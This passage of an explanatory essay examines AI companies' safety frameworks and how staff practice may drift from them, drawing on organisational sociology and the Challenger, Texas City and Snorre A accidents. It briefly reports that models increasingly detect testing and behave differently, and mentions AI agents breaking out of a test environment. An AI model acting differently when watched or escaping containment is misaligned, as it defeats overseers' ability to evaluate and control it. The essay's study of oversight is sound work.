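# AI Companies' Written Safety Frameworks and How Their Staff Actually Work

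## What AI safety frameworks are, and how organisations come to say one thing and do another

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tests its models for, which results call for stronger safeguards or a halt, and who in the company decides. Developers began publishing them in 2023, and the best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They address very large harms. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

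A framework has an effect only if staff run the tests and read the results, and an executive with a launch date accepts that the date will slip. Readers cannot tell from the text how far staff do these things because of the framework, or whether staff believe what their company has published. Sociologists and safety researchers have studied the same problem in schools, factories and hazardous industries since the 1970s, and most of the terms that follow come from their work.

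### What a framework contains

Many of the actions in a framework are if-then commitments, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, called the threshold, the developer responds in a stated way. For instance, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons, the developer would tighten its security, restrict access to the model and monitor its use in real time.

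OpenAI's framework, for example, tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, for example by giving people with only basic technical training real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" when it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model would qualify if it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. The Safety Advisory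 Group, an internal panel of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model the company had classified that way.

For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) lists both the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and the measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. The company states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the dangers its models pose and whether their benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment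 is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before any external launch (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A safety case is a detailed argument, with evidence, that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company extends the review to large-scale internal use. An update in April 2026 added a lower tier of levels so that staff can spot less extreme risks sooner.

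Most major models also come with a system card, in which the developer describes the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. A company's frameworks, system cards and official statements make up its formal safety narrative, which is its public account of its own safety.

### Where the documents came from

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. One of the people who developed it with METR recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the policy's later rewriting, that the first goal was to create "forcing functions". The founders hoped that a company would hurry to build certain protections if it had declared it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without them. They wanted to change what happened inside the company, so that engineers would have time and budget for safety work that they would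 otherwise have struggled to get.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework, and four more have since joined them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The other eight had not. METR also counted what each of the twelve documents contained.

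| Element | Frameworks that contain it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
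| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every developer on the list kept the right to revise its document, and four (Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI) stated no condition under which they would stop developing a model. The documents also change quickly. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR used in its count. In the current version, Anthropic commits to delaying development in particular circumstances, such as when it clearly leads its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Some of what began as voluntary is now required by law in California and the European Union.

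Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain how effective these frameworks are. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers comply, partly because developers release little information and partly because no standard audit exists. Bengio and colleagues also cite an earlier study of other voluntary promises by AI companies, which found that companies had kept some and neglected others.

### Why an organisation adopts a rule and works around it

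The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan published the classic explanation in 1977. They argued that an organisation needs the acceptance of outsiders such as funders, regulators, customers and the press. Outsiders can rarely judge the work itself, so they look for structures that their society takes as signs of a well-run organisation, such as a safety office, a code of conduct or a planning department. The organisation therefore adopts those structures, whether or not they help with the work. Often they don't, or they clash with each other, and following them to the letter would slow everything down. So managers keep the daily work separate from them by inspecting little, keeping goals vague and trusting that everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling.

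Nobody has to lie for this to happen. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which applies the theory to technology companies, gives the example of a school principal who introduces a formal scheme to improve teaching. The principal is not in the classroom, and the teachers carry on much as before. The principal is sincere, and the school gets credit for the scheme.

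AI developers face the kind of pressure Meyer and Rowan described. In Seoul, governments asked them for frameworks, and a company without one now looks careless. Companies therefore have reason to publish a framework whether or not they follow it, so its existence is weak evidence of how they work. The framework may still guide what staff do, but the only way to find out is to look at their daily work.

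In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, the kind Meyer and Rowan described, an organisation has a written policy but does not follow it in daily work. In means-ends decoupling, which is subtler, people follow the policy, but following it does little for the goal it was written to serve. Bromley and Powell argued that this second kind is becoming more common. As Ali and colleagues summarise the argument, outsiders now demand so much transparency that an organisation caught ignoring its own policy looks immoral, so organisations put their policies into practice. Outsiders find it much harder to see whether the practice achieves anything. The danger is greatest where results are hard to measure and where some of the staff champion a cause that comes from outside the organisation. AI safety fits that description closely,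 since there is nothing to measure when a catastrophe does not happen.

Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety policy describes a mild case of policy-practice decoupling. The findings date from October 2024 and are still on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). Staff finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right at least for the three-day delay. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, reasoning that rushing makes tests worse.

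A gap between rule and practice can close because staff change how they work or because the company changes the rule. GovAI, commenting on Anthropic's larger 2026 rewrite, judged it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. That is reasonable for any single revision, but a company that always changed its rules to match existing practice would have a perfect compliance record even though its framework had never constrained anyone.

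The tests are the obvious place to look for means-ends decoupling. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently than they would in real use. A company could therefore run every evaluation in its framework on time and still learn less than it thinks about how the model will behave after release. Outside checks can have the same weakness. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it kept its main procedural commitments. Under its policy, the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean report would be good evidence against policy-practice decoupling, but not against means-ends decoupling. Anthropic separately provides for outside experts to criticise the reasoning in its Risk Reports, but requires this only in certain cases, such as when the public version of a report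 on a highly capable model omits important information.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters. It lists risk management done for its own sake among the hazards that incentives create. For example, people fill in a form because their manager checks it.

### When a company starts to mean it

A policy that was mainly for show can come to govern daily work. The sociologist Tim Hallett described this process, called recoupling, in 2010, after long observation of an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had long professed accountability, while its teachers ran their classrooms as they saw fit. Then a new principal began to enforce the official standards, checking lessons and grading and expecting the paperwork to match what happened in the classroom. Teachers became unsure what good work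 was and what others expected of them, and some organised against her.

Ali and colleagues use "recoupling" more hopefully, for what employees achieve when they build alliances inside a company and bring its policies, practices and results back into line. Hallett's study of a school shows how distressing that process can be for staff. An AI company that began to enforce a neglected framework might well have delayed launches, angry meetings and departures, which outsiders could mistake for a breakdown in safety. A lack of conflict wouldn't show that a company follows its framework either, since an organisation whose practices are thoroughly decoupled from its policies is also quiet.

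### What people say they do

Decoupling is a property of organisations, but Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, found a similar split in individuals, which they described in *Theory in Practice* (1974). A manager might say that she would hold a launch if a safety test went badly. This is her espoused theory, the principle that she says guides her. Her theory-in-use is the principle that would explain her actions, which an observer could infer from several launches. If she responded to each of the last four bad results by asking for a retest and shipping on schedule, her theory-in-use is something like "find a reading of the results that lets us ship". She is probably not being dishonest. Argyris and Schön thought that people are often unaware of the difference, so asking them about it more insistently does not help much.

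Interviews and surveys can establish only a limited amount about a safety framework, because they record espoused theory, which is what people say guides their work. Dated records of decisions come closer to theory-in-use, which is what actually guides it, but companies seldom release them.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel makes a related distinction between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is the task as the people who write procedures picture it, with the right tools, enough time and instructions that cover every case. Work as done is the task as it happens on a particular day, perhaps with a broken tool and two other deadlines. Workers adjust constantly, and their adjustments are a large part of why things usually go well, so Hollnagel does not treat the difference as misconduct.

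A framework's drafters might assume that evaluators will receive the finished model three weeks before launch. If the model in practice keeps changing until the last few days, the evaluators may test an earlier version and argue that the differences are small. This may be sensible, but it could also be sensible nine times and badly wrong the tenth, when the late changes happen to add a dangerous skill. By then everyone is used to the shortcut. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

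### Culture, climate and uptake

Writers often confuse two further terms, safety culture and safety climate. An organisation's safety culture is the lasting habits and assumptions about danger that its members share. The phrase spread from the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Members don't notice much of their own culture, because they never think to question such things as whether a junior engineer may interrupt a senior one. Safety climate is a narrower term for staff's perceptions, at a given time, of how much safety counts where they work. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced a questionnaire for it in 1980, in a study of Israeli factories. In a typical question, staff might be asked whether managers would accept a delay for the sake of safety. A climate can change in a month, after a dismissal or a bad launch, but a culture takes years to change, and a single survey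 is poor evidence of it.

Neither term refers to any document. "Uptake" is a useful word for how staff relate to a safety framework in particular. It covers whether they know the framework, whether they use it in decisions, and whether they believe what it says. Hypothetical employees show how someone can do one of these without the others.

A product manager has read the framework closely because customers ask about it, and she can recite its thresholds. But none of her decisions depend on them, and she privately thinks of the document as marketing.

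An engineer can follow his company's safety framework every week without knowing that it exists or having an opinion on whether it makes anyone safer. For example, the company's release software may not let him ship a model until the evaluation team has signed a form, so he waits for the form.

A new recruit joined the company because of its reputation for caution, and he is sure that it would stop if a model became dangerous. He could not name one threshold in its safety framework, and his job does not involve them. His belief is sincere, but it rests more on the company's reputation than on anything in the framework.

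Combinations also matter. The hardest case to detect is probably an evaluator who knows every clause and runs every test on schedule, but expects that management would rewrite the threshold if a valuable model crossed it. An auditor would find her records perfect, but couldn't tell from them whether she would fight for an inconvenient result.

Each part of uptake therefore needs its own evidence. A short quiz would show what staff know, decision records would show what they use, and an anonymous survey might show what they believe. Companies' measures tend to cover only one or two of these. Anthropic, for example, has committed to sharing its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which should help them to know what the company has concluded. It also keeps a channel for anonymous reports of noncompliance, which may reveal where practice departs from the policy. Neither measure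 would reveal that staff had stopped believing in the policy. Even complete uptake would not rule out means-ends decoupling, since everyone in a company can know, use and believe in a framework whose tests miss the danger.

### A halt clause in five steps

Uptake matters most for a framework's most important clauses, because they can depend on several people each doing their part. Suppose a framework has one rule, that the company halts a launch if the model crosses a threshold. For the rule to work, an engineer must run the test, an analyst must notice that the result is over the threshold, the analyst's manager must report it upwards, an executive must believe the report, and the chief executive must act on it.

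Suppose that each of them does so nine times in ten, which is a good rate for busy people. If the steps are independent, meaning that success or failure at one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all five happen is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

The halt clause holds about 59% of the time, so roughly four dangerous models in ten are released. A single lapse anywhere in the chain defeats the clause. It lacks the redundancy of defence in depth, which Bengio and colleagues describe as several independent safeguards between a hazard and the public, any one of which can prevent the harm. Five such safeguards that each stop nine attacks in ten would together let through one in 100,000.

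Both sums depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Kroll and colleagues criticise organisations that multiply small probabilities of component failure, because the product gives them a false sense of control. Failures in real organisations are not random, because they have common causes and people react to one another.

If each of the five steps happens nine times in ten, the clause can hold anywhere from 50% of the time (when no two lapses coincide) to 90% (when they always do), depending on how the steps are related. The average also doesn't show when the lapses occur. Suppose that four launches in five are unhurried and everyone does every step. In the fifth, the company is racing a competitor, and each step independently happens only half the time. Each step still happens nine times in ten overall, and the clause holds for about 81% of launches, compared with 59% if all lapses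 were independent. But it holds for only about 3% of the rushed launches. Those are probably the launches that matter most, because an unusually capable model is the most likely to cross a threshold and is also the one the company most wants to release.

People also learn from what happens at later steps. A manager who has twice reported a bad result and seen the launch go ahead may not report the third, so a failure at the last step can weaken the earlier ones. Seeing an executive stop a launch, on the other hand, may encourage reporting more than training does. An auditor who sampled each step separately would miss these effects, because he would find 90% compliance at every step whether the lapses were scattered across launches or all fell in the rushed ones.

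## The Challenger launch, the Texas City refinery and the Snorre platform

Outsiders can rarely compare an organisation's safety documents with its daily work, but after a serious accident investigators can demand records and question staff. They did so after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a gas blowout at the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A in 2004 and an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. Surveys of what staff believed also exist for the platform and the refinery, one from before the accident and one from after it.

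### Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings should have held it in. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that gas sometimes eroded the seals.

NASA dealt with the O-ring erosion openly. Diane Vaughan recalls in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that when NASA first found erosion, it tested the joint and thought it understood the cause. The next launch went well. A few launches later the erosion came back, but a second O-ring behind the damaged one kept the gas in. NASA waived its requirements for the seals and kept flying with small amounts of erosion. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers also added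 heat-resistant putty to the joint. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk.

Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the evidence looked less alarming then than it does now. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and many of its parts did something unexpected on every mission. Engineers would find damage after one flight and little or none after the next, which suggested that their latest fix had worked. Some damage was worse than any they had seen, but it came from circumstances so unusual that they did not expect it to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Deviance became normal as each decision slightly widened what engineers would accept and each safe landing seemed to prove them right.

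The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if every launch had carried a one in twenty chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had about a 29% chance of getting through all 24 (0.95^24).

On the evening before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference that NASA should wait because the cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. NASA's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. Engineers had once had to prove that a shuttle was safe to fly, but now those who wanted to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The engineers had so little data on cold launches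 that nobody could have proved either, so the decision depended on which side had the burden of proof.

NASA had a procedure for catching such mistakes. Before each launch, staff put every engineering risk through the Flight Readiness Review, which had four tiers and encouraged participants to attack one another's conclusions. The senior reviewers knew about the erosion, but they depended on the project engineers for data and analysis, and the project engineers had concluded that the erosion was acceptable. The engineers passed that conclusion up the tiers, and the reviewers ratified it. NASA's own safety staff could not run independent tests, and an outside safety panel inspected only occasionally. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the way NASA divided its work made it hard for the people responsible for oversight to see how serious the problem was.

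Neither process requires anyone to lie or break a rule. NASA's managers did ground the shuttle for faults they recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Managers and engineers followed procedure strictly, and even the waivers were official. Because they had followed procedure, they were convinced they had done everything possible for safety. NASA's staff had taken up the rules, in that they knew them, used them and believed in them.

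The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more of the blame on individuals, especially managers who had not reported problems to their superiors. NASA transferred some of them, others took early retirement, and the agency improved its tracking of faults. Then in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to falling foam, which staff had also seen for years and learned to accept. Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, takes the repetition as evidence that the cause lay in the organisation. Her argument is persuasive, though NASA never fully tried the structural remedy the commission had recommended, a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office without the authority, and local safety teams still got their funding from the activities they oversaw.

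### Texas City

The explosion at Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, studied safety management and culture at all five of BP's American refineries but did not investigate the cause of the explosion.

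Its most important distinction was between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety is about slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, and it depends on work such as inspecting equipment and maintaining alarms. BP had a stated goal of "no accidents, no harm to people", and it had greatly reduced personal injuries. Its executives took the declining injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, but a refinery can become very good at preventing falls while its emergency shutdown devices go unchecked.

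BP therefore had both kinds of decoupling. Its refineries did not comply on time with its internal standards for inspections, critical alarms and the investigation of near misses. It succeeded in improving personal safety, but that did little to prevent explosions. The panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. It found that head office had sent the refineries so many well-meant initiatives that staff were overloaded, which may have made the refineries less safe.

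To learn what staff believed, the panel interviewed them and gave the refineries' workforce a questionnaire about process safety, covering topics such as hazard reporting, training, support from supervisors and the state of procedures and equipment. Managers tended to give more favourable answers than operators and maintenance workers. The same pattern occurs in other industries, and it makes a company-wide average misleading. An operator who resets the alarms every night probably knows better than a manager whether they are reliable.

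Trust also varied among the refineries. The panel described Cherry Point as very open and trusting, and Carson as generally so. Texas City, Toledo and Whiting lacked that trust, although Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving. Yet the panel found that staff at all five had tolerated serious departures from safe practice. Trust between managers and workers makes it easier to report problems, but people don't report a practice they no longer see as a problem.

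The panel published its questionnaire for others to use. *The impact of the BP baker report* describes a survey, conducted two years later, of 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list. Respondents thought the panel's findings applied well beyond BP, but indicated that few organisations had given the questionnaire to their own staff.

### Snorre A

On 28 November 2004 a crew was pulling tubing out of a damaged well beneath Snorre A, a floating platform in the North Sea with 216 people on board. The tubing sucked gas up behind it, and soon gas that a spark could have ignited was bubbling up through the sea around the platform. Helicopters took most people off. The 35 who stayed stopped the leak the next morning by pumping heavy mud into the well, and nobody died. Lindberg reports in *Blowout on Snorre A* that Norway's petroleum regulator attributed this to chance and favourable circumstances.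 The regulator ranked the blowout among the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian continental shelf.

The regulator identified 28 breaches of regulations. Staff of the operator, Statoil (now Equinor), had not followed the company's governing documents, properly assessed the risks or met the requirements for barriers in the well. Statoil had taken over the platform less than two years before without asking for an independent review of its technical condition, according to World Oil (2008). Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), the company's own summary of a later study, adds that professional objections and critical questions "have not been sufficiently welcomed".

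Researchers happened to have surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003, before the blowout. In *Assessing Safety Culture*, Antonsen compared the results with two investigations of the blowout. The survey had given a favourable picture, and the investigators gave a very different one. Antonsen concluded that such surveys have little power to predict accidents. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes the relationship between the survey and the investigations as inverse.

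The mismatch has several possible explanations. Staff may have described the standards they believed in, which Argyris and Schön would call their espoused theory. The survey covered the platform, but 21 of the 28 breaches occurred onshore, during planning, so it may have missed many of the people involved. A year also passed between the survey and the accident, while the new operator was reorganising the work.

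The investigators' side of the comparison also has a weakness, because their reasoning about culture can be close to circular. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, studied how the Norwegian authorities wrote about culture in accident reports. Investigators typically said that a company had a poor culture when its staff had broken many rules, and sometimes then used the poor culture to explain the broken rules. Anyone who looks for a bad culture after an accident is likely to find one, whatever an earlier survey said. Still, the 28 breaches are specific findings that don't depend on any theory of culture, and a survey that gave no hint of them is of little use as a warning.

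### What a climate survey can show

One accident cannot settle whether surveys predict accidents in general, because a workplace with an excellent safety climate will sometimes be unlucky. Psychologists have therefore pooled many studies that compare safety climate with injury records. In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.39 between a work group's shared climate and its accidents and injuries, but only about −0.14 for an individual's own view of the climate. (A correlation of −1 would mean that a better climate always went with fewer injuries, and 0 that the two were unrelated.) In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.24 when the survey came before the injuries and a slightly stronger one, about −0.29, when it came after. Part of the link therefore arises because accidents lower people's opinion of safety where they work. This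 makes the Baker Panel's questionnaire harder to interpret, because staff filled it in after the explosion.

These correlations are real but modest. Suppose a company ranks its sites by climate and by injuries, and splits each ranking in half. With a correlation of −0.24, and if both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of the sites with better climates will be in the half with fewer injuries, compared with 50% by chance. With −0.39, it will be about 63%. An insurer with a thousand sites could make use of that difference, but the manager of a single platform could learn very little from it.

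The pooled studies also count mostly ordinary injuries, since these are common enough to analyse. BP's executives made their mistake with the same kind of data. A climate survey that predicts sprained ankles may not predict explosions, and disasters are too rare for anyone to check. So the pooled correlations don't refute Antonsen, whose doubt concerns major accidents.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had a chance to repeat Antonsen's comparison in a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. In 2013, a few weeks after they had surveyed the squadron's safety culture, one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor while taxiing. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members had answered the survey. For each of 28 topics, they chose which of five descriptions of behaviour best fitted their squadron. On one question about rules, 63% chose the description the researchers ranked highest, in which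 commanders trust crews to recognise when a rule should be doubted. The accident investigators then named departures from rules and procedures among the causes.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that any predictive value the survey had was inverse. One accident and 31 replies are too little evidence for that conclusion, and their own results are mixed. Respondents said that crew members had the authority to act on their own judgement of safety, and the investigators found the same. On rules, however, the survey and the investigation used opposite standards. The researchers scored trust in crews' judgement about rules as maturity, while the investigators treated departures from the rules as failures. A survey score depends on its designers' theory of what makes work safe, which may be wrong.

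Surveys are more useful for finding differences to investigate, such as the one between BP's managers and its operators, and interviews can help explain them. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports that questionnaires and interviews gave different pictures of Norway's rail administration in 2010, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. The administration then put a lot of effort into improvements, but a follow-up in 2011 suggested that these improvements had the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to fix.

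Drew Rae and David Provan's 2019 distinction between safety work and the safety of work helps to explain such results. Safety work is everything an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits, training, risk assessments and surveys. The safety of work is how well it protects people from harm as they do their jobs. Rae and Provan argue, much as Meyer and Rowan did, that safety work reassures regulators and staff whether or not it prevents accidents. It may well prevent them too, but someone has to check this for each activity. NASA's Flight Readiness Review involved a great deal of safety work, but on the O-rings it added almost nothing to the safety of work. AI companies' tests, system cards and staff surveys are also safety work.

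### Do the same mechanisms operate at AI companies?

Barkett and colleagues compare Challenger with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and argue that all four now operate at once among AI developers.

| Mechanism | Example from an older industry | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI |
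|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | Commercial and national rivalry makes safety tests look like obstacles |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally, so nobody analysed them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
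| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Developers write, apply and enforce their own frameworks |

The last row is the easiest to confirm, because the frameworks state who makes the decisions. The other rows depend on what happens inside the companies, for which there is little evidence. Barkett and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical". For example, they state that the burden of proof in AI has shifted to those who urge caution, as it did at NASA, but they cite mainly theoretical writing about AI races, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and no record of an AI company's launch decision. For structural secrecy, they rely on public statements by safety researchers who resigned. These researchers had worked inside the companies, but people who resign in protest are unlikely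 to be typical of the staff. Barkett and colleagues also mention an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which AI agents broke out of a test environment, but one incident cannot show a gradual drift.

As written, the frameworks tend to put the burden of proof on those who want to launch, as OpenAI's does for models rated High. This could matter a good deal. Kroll and colleagues argue that letting staff raise concerns changes little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive, and a threshold is such an agreement. They also cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the dissent was an exercise. But NASA was also once supposed to establish safety before each flight, so we can't tell from a written rule who will actually bear the burden of proof the night before a launch.

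The organisations' ages are a further difficulty. NASA had mature procedures in 1986, and Boeing had decades of experience with the 737, while none of the leading AI developers is much more than a decade old. Barkett and colleagues think this makes AI more dangerous, since companies' current practice becomes the standard by default. It also makes "normalisation of deviance" a less exact description. An O-ring was not supposed to erode at all, so engineers could measure how far they had departed from the design, but no one has settled how often a model may mislead its testers. A company whose standards were too low from the start has not drifted, and restoring its old habits would not help. A framework partly solves this by giving the company its own norm, against which departures can be judged at least until the company rewrites it.

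The choice of cases is probably the most serious weakness. Barkett and colleagues picked accidents with exhaustive records, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to disaster. Deadlines, past success and division of labour exist in almost every large organisation, and most never have a catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in all five of the industries it covered. AI companies therefore probably have it too, but the more widespread it is, the less its presence helps predict which organisations will fail. To learn what does predict failure, researchers would need to study comparable organisations that had the same four mechanisms and stayed safe.

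AI developers are also more aware of these dangers than NASA was before Challenger. They employ large safety teams, and some of their leaders warn publicly about catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough while the structure stays the same. The loss of Columbia in 2003 supports their argument, since NASA staff already knew the story of the O-rings by then.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell drift from learning using public documents. A company that is learning would revise its framework after new findings about safety and make its thresholds more precise or stricter, while one that is normalising deviance would revise after competitors' moves and make its language more permissive. Researchers could start on this now, but they will often struggle to tell which cause prompted a revision, because a competitor's new model can be both a commercial threat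 and new evidence about risk. They would also miss any company that left its text unchanged but applied it more loosely, much as NASA kept its demanding launch review while accepting more and more erosion.

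## What interviews and an experiment found about AI ethics principles in technology companies

Technology companies published ethical principles for AI before any of them had a safety framework. The principles usually promise fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, and many companies hired ethics staff to put them into practice. Researchers have since asked those staff, and the engineers and managers around them, what difference the principles make. The harms the principles address are mostly smaller than those a safety framework covers. A typical example is an algorithm that works worse for one group of people than for another. But staff face the same problem of turning a published commitment into daily work.

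### Ethics staff without authority

For their study of decoupling, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at companies with at least 6,000 employees. Four worked in machine learning and had no ethics role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They did not watch anyone do their job, so the evidence is mainly testimony. They approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Frustrated staff may have been more willing to talk than satisfied staff, though fear probably kept some of the most frustrated from taking part.

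The ethics workers seldom met open opposition to their goals. Engineers and product managers mostly said they would be happy to help, but they resisted when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Executives set those dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted the ethics workers only after training the model, when a serious recommendation meant redoing finished work just before a deadline. The ethics workers had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage.

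Companies also judged teams by numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, which rarely included a measure of ethics. One interviewee had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its AI products alone than by adding friction to make them more responsible. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company pursued engagement by default. The burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to slow down, as it had at NASA on the eve of the Challenger launch.

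Because ethics staff could not order changes, they relied on persuasion and on knowing the right people. Reorganisations were frequent, and one intern had three bosses in three months. These changes broke up working relationships and scattered what earlier teams had learned.

Raising a problem was also personally risky. One man had started his company's work on AI ethics and later left. He had realised that if something went wrong close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and would in effect have to become a whistleblower, without protection. Promotions depended on launches and targets, so even a mild objection could harm someone's career. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

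Some people outside the ethics teams were almost unaware of all this. A director at a large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of an ethics team at their company. With so few replies, the true share of managers who had heard of one could be anything from under 1% to over 60%, but the replies suggest that some ethics teams were almost unknown to the managers they most needed to influence.

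*Minimum Viable Ethics*, a 2024 study by Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer, describes a similar lack of power among 26 people interviewed about their work on AI ethics in industry. These staff made progress by presenting ethics as preparation for regulation or as quality control. Ali and colleagues' interviewees did much the same. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

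This tactic works when the ethical choice also improves the product or keeps the company within the law, but it is much less useful when that choice is to delay a good product or not build it. Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that the tactic leaves companies with a narrow version of ethics, the "minimum" in their title. That version excludes a clause that halts a launch, because the halted model may be the best the company has ever made.

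### An experiment with a code of ethics

Interviews cannot show how staff would have behaved if their company had published no principles. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the effect of a written code directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The code belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, which says it intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions.

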